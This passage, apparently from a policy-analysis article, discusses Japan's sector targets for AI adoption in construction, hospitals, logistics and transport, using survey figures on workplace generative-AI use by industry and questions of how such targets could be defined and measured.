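| Logistics | Drivers spend 17% less time on loading and similar tasks than in fiscal 2024 | 2030 |
| Public transport | 10,000 self-driving vehicles in operation | Fiscal 2030 |

The council also agreed to review about 16,000 laws and regulations by March 2027 to remove obstacles to AI. For example, a rule that requires a person to inspect something by eye can prevent a company from using a camera and software instead.

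There is good evidence that these industries use little AI. In July 2025 the research company InfoCom Research asked 96,156 workers across Japan about generative AI at their workplace. 日本時事新聞 gives the results that officials showed the expert panel in October:

| Industry | Workers whose employer uses generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
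| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Medicine, nursing care and welfare | 8.9% |

The definition is generous because it includes employers that were only testing AI or let volunteers use it. Officials also presented figures showing that, compared with the world average, people in Japan used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, more for computing and office jobs and less for jobs in transport, restaurants, and architecture and engineering. One company's chatbot is a narrow basis for comparison, but the pattern matches the survey.

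A newer figure for construction comes from a contractors' association, which found that 18.7 percent of its member companies used AI in their offices or on building sites, according to DECN's *Nearly 20% of Japanese Construction Industry Group Members Utilize AI* (July 2026). To reach 50 percent by 2030, the share would have to grow by seven to nine points a year. This looks achievable, since AI use among Japanese companies overall has recently grown much faster. It would be harder if the target covers every licensed builder, because Japan has more than 400,000 of them and many are tiny firms that belong to no such association.

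Hospitals have no comparable starting point. The 8.9 percent figure combines them with care homes and welfare services, and counts workers rather than institutions. It also covers only generative AI, while the report on the action plan refers to AI in general. A hospital that uses software to find tumours on scans but has no chatbot might therefore already count towards the 50 percent target.

### Which targets anyone can check

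The 80 percent target in the press reports of December 2025 had no deadline, so the government could never have missed it. The main advantage of the targets for construction firms and hospitals is that they have deadlines, so an observer in 2031 should be able to say whether Japan met them.

However, the population target was easier to check in one respect, because the communications ministry's yearly survey already covers public use. For the new targets, the press report does not define "use" or name the survey that will measure it. If one clerk summarising a meeting with a chatbot is enough to make a firm a user, a construction firm could count even if work on its building sites stayed the same. This would be common, since 89.3 percent of the contractors that used AI had chatbots for tasks such as documents, minutes and translation, according to DECN.

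Hospitals should be the easiest to count. Japan has only about 8,000, and the health ministry already collects data from them regularly, so it could add a question on AI. The government would need a large sample of builders, including very small firms. It should also publish the share of workers employed by firms that use AI, because in a share of firms, a company with three employees counts as much as one with 10,000.

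Both sector targets address the labour shortage more directly than a target for the whole population. A retired person who starts using a chatbot raises the national percentage but doesn't free up any workers. Construction companies and hospitals have trouble finding staff, and many of their employees spend hours on records that AI can help write. About half of the contractors that used AI reported labour savings, of 10 to 30 percent according to DECN's headline. These are the companies' own estimates, and cutting the time spent on documents by 10 percent saves less than 10 percent of total working time.

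The targets for workload, overtime and drivers' time measure more directly what the government wants AI to achieve. Murakami, the head of the AI Safety Institute, made the same distinction at the October meeting when she called AI adoption a means, not an end. The planned saving in construction equals the work of 48,000 people, or about 1 percent of the industry's workforce of nearly 5 million. This modest figure sounds far smaller than a target of 50 percent of firms, but it is a more accurate measure of relief.

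Japan could also reach some of these targets without AI. Nurses may stay longer because their pay rises, and overtime may fall because a care home accepts fewer residents or its staff stop recording extra hours. The government could partly separate the effect of AI from these other causes by comparing hospitals and care homes that introduce AI with similar ones that have not yet done so. The 30 percent targets also need a base year, and the press report gives one only for drivers' time.

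Targets for particular industries also leave out people who are not in work. They would not show whether older people or those in rural areas were falling behind, although the second plan promises to remove such gaps. A population figure can show this if officials count regular use and publish the results by age and region.
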